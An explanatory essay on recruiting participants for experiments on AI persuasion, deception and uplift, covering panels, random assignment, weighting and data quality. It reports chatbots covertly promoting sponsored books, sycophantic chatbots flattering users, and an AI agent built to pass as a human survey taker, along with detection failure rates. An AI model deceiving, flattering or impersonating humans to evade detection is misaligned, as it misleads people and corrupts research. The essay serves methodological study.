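# Recruiting human participants for experiments on AI persuasion, deception and capability uplift

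## The experiments and the people who take part in them

Researchers run experiments with human participants to learn what AI systems can do to people or for them. A persuasion experiment measures how far a message or a conversation changes people's attitudes or actions. In a deception experiment, participants interact with an AI that misleads them, and researchers record what the participants do and whether they notice. An uplift experiment measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than comparable people do without one. The conclusions that any of these experiments can support depend a good deal on who took part.

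In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid adults in the United Kingdom to discuss a political issue with an AI instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In such a conversation, the AI is the persuader and the participant is the persuadee.

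In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. They did not tell most participants about the sponsorship. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search page listed them near the top.

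In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no relevant training eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group finished the core tasks.

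### How the comparison works

All three studies assigned participants to groups at random. If Salvi and colleagues had let readers choose between the chatbot and the search page, those who chose the chatbot might also have been people who take recommendations easily, and nobody could have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of that trait. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure, and luck matters less as the groups grow. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would produce, the cause is the treatment, meaning whatever one group received and the other, the control group, did not.

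The treatment effect is a subtraction:

treatment effect = average outcome in the treatment group − average outcome in the control group

For the book buyers, that gives 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8 percentage points, which is the difference between the two percentages. The same result can be expressed in relative terms by saying that the rate nearly tripled. In the political experiments, effects are measured in points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 10 means that the treatment group's average rating ended 10 points above the control group's. Everybody may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

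Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations rather than scale points. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If agreement ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. Readers can then compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point one, but the reported effect also depends on who takes part. The same 5-point shift looks bigger in a group whose members held similar views to begin with, because the group's standard deviation is smaller.

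The effect also depends on what the control group gets. The persuasive chatbot's effect drops from 38.8 points to 34.4 when it is compared with a chatbot that only put the sponsored books first. Hong and colleagues let their control group search the web and watch videos, so their trial measures what AI adds to internet access.

Their result also shows the difference between "uplift" and "treatment effect". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" only for an improvement, while a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. In the virus trial, the difference in completion rates was about −1.4 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance with groups of that size.

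### Where the participants come from

Most online experiments recruit from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take studies for pay. Nobody drew them at random from the population. Opt-in panels vary a great deal in who does the recruiting and checking. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, sort vendors into direct panels, marketplaces and hybrids of the two. (Prolific, the direct panel that academics know best, funded that audit and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*)

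A direct panel, such as Prolific, recruits, verifies and pays its own members. Prolific began recruiting in 2014 through social media posts, flyers on university campuses and a referral scheme, and now relies mainly on word of mouth and social media. New members join a waiting list, then go through three verification steps that take about 15 minutes, as Prolific's *Earn money to help world-changing research* explains. They answer questions on topics such as age, sex, nationality and first language, and researchers use the answers to filter who sees a study. Researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends £9 or $12. In its advertising copy, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, Prolific promises that it never relies on other panels.

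The pool of participants is large but limited. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Prolific had 101,954 active members in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Hackenburg and Tappin's three experiments had 76,977 participants, all British. A study of that size would have to recruit most of such a pool, or recruit some people more than once.

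A marketplace buys respondents from many outside suppliers and resells access to them. *PanelBook* (2026), a disclosure document from the Portuguese research firm Netsonda, shows what kinds of suppliers there are. When Netsonda's own panel falls short, it can turn to other panels, loyalty-reward communities, sample exchanges and "offer walls", which are lists of small tasks that earn a user rewards inside an app or website. A single survey can draw on more than 150 sources, according to Insight Platforms' *Independent Panelist Verification*, a trade article. Each supplier has its own way of recruiting, checking and rewarding people, and the researcher may not see any of this. The checks matter because fraudsters can make money from surveys. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* describes recent US indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate genuine survey takers and hid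 their locations behind private networks.

Amazon Mechanical Turk fits neither description well. Amazon opened it in late 2005 as a site where anyone could post small jobs, including surveys, for approved workers to do, often for a few cents each. The person who posted a job, not Amazon, had 30 days to decide whether to approve the work and pay for it. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, says that more than 500,000 workers were signed up at one time. Kauffman worked on the site full time after an illness. The workforce Kauffman describes included many carers, single parents and disabled people who could not easily take other jobs, so it was not a cross-section of the population.

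Amazon Mechanical Turk made crowdsourced recruitment popular among academics, but many of them later left it for Prolific over data quality (Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*). Amazon then announced that it would permanently close the site on September 30, 2026, according to a notice reproduced in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Two decades of published experiments still depend on data from its workers.

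The operator of a probability panel draws at random from a list that covers the population, usually of postal addresses or telephone numbers, and invites the people selected. Nobody can volunteer. Raynes and Marlar (2026), of the polling firm Gallup, stress that every person on the list then has a known chance of selection above zero. An analyst can use that chance to work out how many others each respondent stands for, which is impossible when people select themselves. Many of those invited still decline, so the final panel does not represent the country perfectly. Payment for each survey is modest, and Gallup argues that members therefore have little reason to rush or cheat. Gallup runs such a panel and has an interest in the comparison, but the reasoning about incentives is sound. The drawback is price, and Jost (2026) notes in *The Price of Convenience* that even a modest probability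 sample is often beyond an academic budget.

A voter file is the official list of registered voters, usually with addresses and a record of which elections each person voted in. American researchers draw random samples of voters from these files and contact them by post, telephone or text message, with or without payment. Each person's identity is already established, and researchers can use the turnout record to measure an outcome without relying on self-reports. The resulting sample leaves out people who never registered and, in practice, most of those who ignore the message.

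Universities have their own pools of undergraduates, who take part for course credit or small payments and whose identity the university already knows. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compares one such pool with four commercial sources. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passes for a human survey taker. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he suggests that researchers may have to go back to using students and samples drawn from address lists.

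Participant panels rarely include enough experts, so researchers recruit them individually and check their records. To compare human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters were paid £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation in bonuses and a chance at prizes of up to £1,000. Nineteen professional canvassers cost £140 an hour, while ordinary Prolific members who argued against the same AI received £12 an hour. These rates keep expert groups small, so a few unusual individuals can sway the average.

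### Random assignment and random selection

A study can use random selection to choose its participants and random assignment to decide which condition each one gets. Probability panels and voter files allow random selection. Opt-in panels, student pools and hand-picked groups of experts do not, but researchers can still randomly assign people from any of them to conditions.

Random assignment gives a study internal validity, meaning that the difference between the groups comes from the treatment, but a study can lose this validity later. Participants may drop out after assignment but before researchers measure the outcome (attrition), and if the treatment drives away different sorts of people than the control condition does, the groups no longer match. Members of the control group may secretly use an AI, or the company behind the AI may update it partway through the study. In Hong and colleagues'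 study, 25 of the 153 novices left early or attended poorly, split almost evenly between the groups, and the researchers counted all of them as not having finished.

External validity is how far a result holds for people and settings other than those studied, and random assignment does not improve it. Randomly dividing Prolific members into two groups makes the groups comparable to each other, but it does not make them representative of the voters a political campaign might target, who never signed up to take paid surveys. Salvi and colleagues' readers were choosing a book that cost them nothing, while shoppers on a retail site spend money. Four in five of the laboratory novices were undergraduates, but the person biosecurity officials worry about has a motive, may have savings, and does not have to stop after eight weeks.

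Such experiments can still be useful. Jost, who is otherwise hard on commercial panels, grants that convenience samples are less of a problem in experiments than in opinion polls, because random assignment spreads the sample's oddities over both groups. If panel members trust the government less than other people do, a poll of their trust is wrong by that amount. In an experiment, both groups share the lower trust, so it cancels out when their results are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the unusual trait changes how strongly people react to the treatment. Jost gives the example of a study of how complicated messages affect people's thinking. Students are a poor choice for that study because education directly affects the answer, but they may be fine for a study of whether the source of a message matters.

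The traits that matter in a sample are those that alter the effect, and there is some evidence about which ones do. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and Wagner's team checked 14 characteristics of the persuadees and found that two clearly changed the AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to the stance and 3.7 among those fairly friendly to it, perhaps because the friendly ones had less room to move. It also varied with prior knowledge of the issue, though by less (7.0 points against 5.4). These results are mildly reassuring about panels with the wrong mix of ages or incomes, but less so about panels whose members know unusually much or little about politics, which demographic quotas do not correct. The test also covered only people who were willing to take part.

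### The measured effect as a weighted sum

A short formula makes this exact. Divide the participants into kinds, numbered 1 to n. Let p be the share of participants who belong to a kind, and let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the average treatment effect on people of that kind. Then

measured effect = p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + … + pₙτₙ

where the shares add up to one. The reasoning takes two steps. The average outcome in each group is the average for each kind, weighted by its share, and random assignment makes the shares the same in both groups apart from luck. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore leaves each kind's own effect, multiplied by its share.

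The effect in the wider population is the same sum with the population's shares, π, in place of the sample's. The error from using the wrong people is the difference between the two sums:

(p₁ − π₁)τ₁ + (p₂ − π₂)τ₂ + … + (pₙ − πₙ)τₙ

If the treatment affects every kind of person equally, even a very unrepresentative sample doesn't bias the estimated average effect. If the effects differ, the estimate is generally biased, and recruiting more participants from the same source doesn't fix it because the proportions stay wrong.

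Participants can be grouped by age or political party. In data from paid online studies, it matters at least as much whether a response came from an attentive person, an inattentive person, someone answering with a chatbot's help, or an AI agent respondent, which is a program built on a language model that completes the study in a person's place. Researchers mostly want to measure the effect on people who give their own answers. Removing every inattentive participant can make the sample less like the public, since many voters also skim what campaigns send them.

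The borders between the kinds are blurry. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes participants who use AI for part of a task from those who use it for the whole task, but places both on a continuum with no clear cutoff. The unwanted kinds do not always shrink the measured effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI-assisted answers shrank an effect and another in which they inflated it.

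The formula also assumes that each participant's kind is fixed before the treatment begins. But a long, dull conversation with a persuasive chatbot may make an attentive participant inattentive, or lead them to get their answers from another chatbot. The two groups would then no longer have the same share of each kind.

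## How far panel members resemble the population

Sorting people into kinds is a simplification, because willingness to take part in studies varies by degree. One person takes a paid study every day, another might try it once if a friend suggested it, and most people never will. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, give a version of the error formula that works person by person. Let r be a person's probability of taking part and τ the treatment effect on that person. Then, apart from luck,

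effect among participants − effect in the population = Cov(r, τ) / r̄

where r̄ is the average of r over the whole population. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average on both quantities, multiply the two distances, and average the products over everyone. The covariance is positive if the people who are likelier to take part are also easier to move, and negative if they are harder to move.

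The formula follows because someone with twice the probability of taking part counts, on average, twice as much in the result. The expected effect among participants is therefore the average of r × τ divided by r̄. The difference between this and the population's average effect, τ̄, is ((average of r × τ) − r̄ × τ̄) / r̄, and the numerator is the covariance of r and τ.

Suppose half of all adults use AI every week and half do not. A persuasive chatbot moves the weekly users by 10 points and the others by 4, so the population average is 7. Weekly users have a 3% chance of joining the study and the others have a 1% chance. Three-quarters of the participants are then weekly users, and the measured effect is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 points, which is 1.5 too high. The formula gives the same result. Weekly users' chance of joining is 0.01 above the average of 0.02, and the effect on them is 3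 points above the average of 7. For the others, both figures are below average by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.03 in each group, so the covariance is 0.03 and the bias is 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 points.

If the chatbot instead moves everyone by 7 points, the measured effect is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 7 = 7. This matches the effect in the population, even though three-quarters of the participants are still weekly users, which would badly skew a poll about AI use.

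*Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* (Moniz, Ramirez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) writes the same error as the product of three factors, which are the correlation between the chance of taking part and the effect, the spread of the effects, and the spread of the chances relative to their average. In the first example that is 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If any factor is zero, the error is zero.

### Quotas and weights

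To use a quota, the researcher decides before recruitment how many women or how many people over 55 the sample should contain, and the panel closes the study to each group once its quota is filled. Weighting is done after the data are collected, when the analyst counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily and the rest less. In the example above, each weekly user would get a weight of 2/3 and everyone else a weight of 2, which brings the estimate back to 7.

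Both methods need a trait that the researcher has measured in the participants and knows for the population. Official US statistics cover age, sex, race and education, but not how much people enjoy arguing with a chatbot. The researcher also has to assume that, within each group, the people who take part react as those who don't would.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited a typical quota sample. Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and take their side. In March 2026, 1,510 Prolific members made ten decisions each, such as how much money to give a stranger or put into a stock fund. They first said which way they were leaning, and for most of the decisions they then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary version of the chatbot mostly offered arguments for what they already wanted to do. It nevertheless pulled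 people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann matched the sample to US adults on gender, race and age:

| Trait | Participants | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 61.6% | 59.9% |
| Average age | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Four-year college degree | 58.7% | 33.6% |

Panel members match the population well on gender and race. Their average age is more than five years too low, perhaps because a panel can fill a quota for older people with members who are barely old enough to qualify. Education had no quota, and graduates are heavily overrepresented.

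Weighting could correct the education gap by counting each graduate as 0.57 of a person (33.6 / 58.7) and each non-graduate as 1.61. The result would be less precise, because non-graduates, a minority of the participants, would have most of the weight. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample would be about as informative as an unweighted one of 1,200. The weights would also correct only for education, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who use AI at least weekly moved closer together after the conversations than other people did, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in fifty. If Prolific has too many weekly users, 0.22 is probably too high for the American public, and education weights would help only to the extent that education and AI use are correlated.

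Researchers disagree about whether weighting an experiment's data is worth the loss of precision. Miratrix and colleagues reanalysed experiments run through the polling firm YouGov and found that weighting barely changed the estimated effects and made them noisier. They advise leaving weights out if the question is only whether an effect exists. But their advice concerns panels that actively recruit a broad sample and supply the weights. For cheaper convenience samples such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, they consider any inference to the population "rather tenuous".

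### Opt-in and probability panels against official figures

Researchers can check a panel by comparing its members' answers with official figures. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compares six samples in this way on 28 subjects, including health, work and voting. The samples totalled 29,937 US adults, who answered the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. Three samples came from probability panels and three from opt-in sources: a marketplace, a single panel and a blend of the two. The researchers weighted all six in the same way.

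In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), the opt-in samples missed official figures by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. The least accurate probability panel had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the most accurate opt-in sample. The gap was wider among adults under 30 (11.2 points for opt-in samples and 3.6 for probability panels) and Hispanic adults (10.8 and 3.6). The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12.

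These errors remained after quotas on age, gender, race and education, and after weighting. Pew Research Center attributes much of the opt-in error to people who answered "yes" to nearly everything, so part of the problem may be careless or dishonest answers rather than who joined. The vendors are anonymous, and the results may not carry over to a direct panel that checks its members more strictly.

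The polling firm Ipsos (2026) cites an average difference of 3.3 points between its large US probability panel and outside benchmarks. Ipsos sells access to that panel, but the figure is in line with Pew's.

In an earlier comparison of online samples, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race and education did little to predict its accuracy on other subjects. By contrast, *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covered 13,053 people, found that samples with demographic quotas came closer to the population on attitudes as well as demographics, though their members often answered less carefully. A researcher choosing between opt-in sources may therefore have to accept less careful answers to get a more representative sample.

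### Experiments repeated on different samples

All these comparisons concern levels, such as how many people work or vote. Selection error in an experiment depends on treatment effects, which no government survey records, but researchers can compare effects by running the same experiment on two samples. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) reanalysed 27 such pairs in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. The original experiments used nationally representative samples, mostly from a probability panel, and the repeats used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Earlier work had found that the average effects in the two versions agreed well. Coppock and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because the treatments affected nearly everybody alike, or because they affected people differently in ways unrelated to who signs up for Mechanical Turk.

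Coppock and colleagues divided each sample by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and compared each subgroup's effect in the original experiment with its effect in the repeat. Of 393 comparisons, 59 (15%) differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of the differences were probably real. But no subgroup had significant effects in opposite directions in the original and the repeat. Within each experiment, most subgroups reacted about as strongly as the whole sample. Coppock and colleagues concluded that effects varied little from person to person, so it hardly mattered who took part. A 2026 correction, *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, gives the number of observations behind the analysis as 69,599, compared with the 101,745 survey responses reported in the paper, but changes none of the estimates.

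*Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post responding to this result, objects that all treatment effects vary and that the useful question is how much. The objection has some force, because Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroups were small, and moderate differences are easy to miss in small groups. In *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, Coppock and McClellan (2019) later reproduced older findings with respondents from Lucid, a marketplace, but warned that what worked for one experiment may not work for the next.

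Such comparisons have a further weakness, because members of probability panels also agreed to take surveys, while most of the people invited refused. If eager people react differently from everyone else, both samples could be wrong in the same direction and still agree. Moniz and colleagues tested this by comparing eager and reluctant members of the panel behind their 50 survey experiments. The eager members joined when the panel first recruited by letter and telephone, as about 6% of those invited do. The panel then picks some of the refusers at random and tries much harder to recruit them, offering $50 for joining and sending interviewers to their doors. About 28% of this reluctant group join.

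The two groups reacted almost identically. Across the 50 experiments, a line fitted to the pairs of effects had a slope of 1.05, where 1 would mean equal effects. The groups differed significantly in four experiments, about as many as chance would produce. This is the best evidence that eagerness to take surveys does not distort ordinary survey experiments, but it does not cover the majority who also turned down the $50.

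All these experiments predate ChatGPT, and how far their results apply to long conversations with an AI is uncertain. A typical survey experiment shows everyone in a group the same text, but in a conversation each participant partly creates their own treatment. Hackenburg and colleagues required participants to exchange only two turns with the AI to earn their fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Someone who types a few words and leaves receives much less persuasion than someone who argues for ten turns. If panel members like chatting more than other people do, they receive more persuasion, the covariance is positive, and the measured effect is larger than it would be in the public.

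But another result from the same experiments suggests that the same arguments work on quite different people, which fits the older finding that effects vary little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the AI models information about the participant, such as initial opinion, age or party, so that the AI could tailor its arguments. Tailoring added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. This evidence is indirect, because people can find the same arguments the most convincing and still differ in how much those arguments change their opinions.

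A direct test would compare the effects of the same AI conversation on a Prolific sample and a probability panel. Without such a test, earlier research makes it reasonable to expect that a study on a panel like Prolific gets the direction of an effect right and its size roughly right. That isn't enough to assume that a 9-point effect on Prolific would also be 9 points in the electorate.

### Traits that quotas leave out

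Familiarity with AI may well change the effect. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questionnaire to two samples of US adults in late 2024. They recruited 1,510 people through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and race. Another 1,099 came from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and this sample was also matched to the census on region, education and income.

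In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. 16% of the Prolific members had no experience of robots or AI, compared with 48% of the others. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific members supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the others. Neither sample was random, so the second isn't a reliable benchmark for the first. But because their answers differ, at least one sample must misrepresent the country, even though both resemble the census in age and sex.

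Pauketat and colleagues then checked whether the measured traits explained the gaps. Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI together accounted for about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. Adjusting for those traits would have widened the gap in how far people attribute minds to AI. Researchers therefore cannot get a sample that resembles the general public by picking Prolific members who seldom use AI. Something else that nobody has measured distinguishes people who join Prolific.

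These figures are two years old, and far more people have talked to a chatbot since. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. Panel members may now differ from the population less in whether they have used AI than in how often they use it and how well they know how it behaves. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount a chatbot's flattery while still taking in its information.

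Willingness to chat at length is harder to correct for, because it affects both whether people join and how much of the treatment they receive. The median participant in the sycophancy experiment spent an hour on it. Each conversation had to last at least two and a half minutes, and the half of participants who chatted most attentively earned a bonus. People who dislike typing to a machine have little reason to accept such a study, and researchers can't weight the sample to make up for their absence because no official figure exists for how common they are. Outside an experiment, these people can close the chat window or ignore a text message inviting them to talk.

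Paying for a probability panel does not fix the overrepresentation of politically interested people, and may make it worse. All three of Pew's probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for voter registration and volunteering. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure, and the third was 3 points too high. People who follow politics closely often know more about an issue before the AI starts arguing, and in the contest between AI and human persuaders, prior knowledge had some effect on the AI's lead.

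Language and country limit the evidence more clearly. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants lived in the United Kingdom, Conlon and Schwardmann's lived in the United States, and the 27 pairs that Coppock and colleagues reanalysed covered only US residents. An effect on people who type in English is weak evidence about a conversation in Hindi, where the AI may also argue less well. Adding countries creates another problem because, as Jost points out, the make-up of online panels varies from country to country. An apparent difference between Germans and Brazilians, for example, may really be a difference between two panels.

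### Large studies and finite pools

Small differences between AI models take very large samples to detect, and samples that large exhaust panels. Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments had more participants than Prolific has active members in the United Kingdom. Probability panels don't solve this problem, since they are also limited in size. The Ipsos panel, for example, has about 60,000 members in the whole United States. Because membership turns over, a long project can reach more people than are active at any one time, but it will also keep recruiting some of the same people.

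In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get participants to sign real British petitions. The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so 18% of the responses came from someone who had already given one. Separate studies also share participants. If two teams each recruited 20,000 people at random from Prolific's 53,504 British members, about 7,500 people would be in both studies. Researchers were reusing participants before chatbot studies began. Four of the Mechanical Turk experiments that Coppock and colleagues reanalysed drew on a single survey wave of 1,913 people.

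Two responses from one person carry less information than responses from two people, so an analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the result's precision. Someone who has already argued with a persuasive chatbot, and perhaps read an explanation of the study afterwards, may also recognise the next such chatbot. Researchers can exclude earlier participants, but that uses up the pool faster, and the scarcest groups run out first. In Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample, 0.7% had not finished high school. If the same share holds for all of Prolific's 101,954 active US members, it has about 700 such members. A single study of 7,000 people that matched the census on education would need nearly all of them.

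Reusing the same panel also makes replications weaker evidence about the public. If ten teams measure AI persuasion on Prolific and all find an effect of about 8 points, the result is probably not due to chance. But their samples share much of Prolific's selection error, so their agreement is little evidence that the effect would be the same size in the public.

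## Inattentive and professional respondents

A sample with the right mix of ages and political views still gives a poor measurement if many of its members don't read what the researchers show them. A message cannot move someone who ignores it, so the treatment effect on that person is zero. If 20% of participants ignore a treatment that moves everyone else by 10 points, then

measured effect = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points

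A study needs about 56% more participants to detect an effect of 8 points than one of 10, because the number required is proportional to 1 / effect², and 1 / 0.8² is about 1.56. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researcher wants the customary 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about 153 people instead of 98. If 30% of participants ignore the treatment, the sample has to roughly double. Inattentive people who click at random may also add noise, which would raise the number further.

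*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) estimates how much inattentive participants diluted the effect measured in a 2011 experiment. Participants read a news article about a Ku Klux Klan rally planned at a university. The article stressed either free speech or public safety. The safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points among all 376 participants, and by an estimated 47.9 points among attentive participants. The ratio implies that about a quarter of the participants weren't paying attention. The margins of error are wide (27 to 45 points for the first estimate and 34 to 62 for the second), so the true dilution could be much smaller or larger.

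### When carelessness inflates a result

Careless answers shrink most effects, but they can make rare behaviours look common. In a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults recruited through the marketplace Lucid, one in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

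If 1% of careful respondents do something and a tenth of the sample says yes to every question, then 10.9% of the sample (0.9 × 1% + 10%) will say they do it. More than nine in ten of those who say yes will be careless respondents. A researcher looking for people with a rare experience, such as having followed dangerous advice from a chatbot, may therefore recruit mostly people who never had it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, attempts to replicate a 2020 US government survey that reported Americans drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19 exposed serious problems with the data.

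In an experiment, careless yes answers cancel out between the groups unless the treatment makes people careless. Suppose 40% of careful participants agree with a statement whether or not they have talked to the AI. Suppose also that 5% of the control group agree with everything, but 15% of the treatment group do so after a tedious conversation with the AI. Agreement is then 0.95 × 40% + 5% = 43% in the control group and 0.85 × 40% + 15% = 49% in the treatment group. The extra careless answers alone produce a 6-point difference that looks like persuasion.

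### An audit of ten platforms

The number of careless participants in a study depends heavily on the vendor. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* is the broadest recent comparison. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples of about 400 each from 10 platforms, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. They scored the human participants on seven behavioural measures of qualities such as consistency, comprehension and honesty. They also recorded participants' devices, how active they were across survey sites, and the cost of the data.

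Direct panels did better than hybrids, which did better than marketplaces, on nearly every measure. The gap between platform types was several times larger than any effect of AI agents or of people using chatbots to answer.

Marketplaces charge less per response than direct panels, but they can cost more per usable response once researchers discard the bad ones. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, using a "90% quality threshold". Bradley is Prolific's chief executive. The size of the gap depends on the threshold, because the cost of a usable response is the price per response divided by the share that pass. For example, if a direct panel charges $2 and a marketplace charges $1, a strict test that passes 50% of the panel's responses and 10% of the marketplace's makes usable responses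 cost $4 and $10. A lenient test that passes 90% and 60% makes them cost $2.22 and $1.67, so the marketplace is cheaper. An earlier comparison by Douglas and colleagues found a similar pattern with a smaller gap: a high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through Qualtrics.

The audit also looked for automated respondents. Its main tool checked each participant's browser environment. Verasight (2026), a survey firm that did well in the audit, says the tool monitors automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools and navigation patterns, among other things. The audit also used six other indicators, including mouse movements and a commercial fraud-risk score. The main tool flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggests old-fashioned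 scripted bots. When the researchers ran AI chatbots through the same survey, they did better than people on nearly all the quality measures.

Prolific funded the audit, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. A third author used to advise the company. The rest are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their work. Sean Westwood, whose own AI agent passes for a human survey taker, declined an invitation to collaborate. He objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not given outside researchers access to the tool, so nobody else can verify the detection rates. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, invites Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks. That would be a useful test, but it would not let outsiders examine the tool.

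Prolific's own pilot does not answer Westwood's objection. The tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems, each run 25 times, and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. This is good evidence about those five systems but says little about an agent designed to evade detection. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found failure rates of 6% to 41% on seven platforms.

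The ranking of platforms by the quality of their human respondents doesn't depend on the secret tool, and Douglas and colleagues also found that respondents on Prolific and CloudResearch were more attentive than those on Mechanical Turk or Qualtrics. It's reasonable to believe the ranking but to be more cautious about the exact costs and the finding that AI agents were nearly absent.

### People who take surveys for a living

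Some panel members take so many surveys that it amounts to a job. They have reasons to understate this when researchers ask, so a team of political scientists instead examined web-browsing records shared by participants in three US samples. The records covered more than 96 million page visits. The team counted someone as a professional if they averaged more than 100 visits a day to survey sites. Signing up, choosing surveys and collecting rewards all count as visits, so a person could reach 100 without taking 100 surveys.

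| Sample | People | Visits that went to survey sites | Professionals | Tried to take a questionnaire more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements, 2018 | 707 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| Lucid, 2019 | 2,222 | 54.6% | 34.7% | 71.5% |
| YouGov, 2018 | 957 | 23.9% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Only about 16% of the Lucid sample agreed to share their browsing history, and people willing to do so for money may also be unusually keen on paid surveys. When the team allowed for this possibility, its lowest estimate of the proportion of professional respondents on Lucid fell to about 20%, which is still high.

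The last column counts people who returned to the same questionnaire at least an hour later, after visiting other pages. These are attempts, not completed duplicates, since many of these people may have found the questionnaire closed to them. The YouGov figure covers only questionnaires on other sites, because the records could not reveal repeats of YouGov's own surveys. Requiring a gap of a whole day instead of an hour lowers the Lucid figure only to 68.2%.

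Repeat entries can do more damage in an experiment than in a poll. Someone who takes part twice may be in the control group once and the treatment group once, and will know what the study is about the second time. Researchers therefore need to block repeat entries before assigning people to groups, which is harder on a marketplace, where the same person can arrive through two suppliers.

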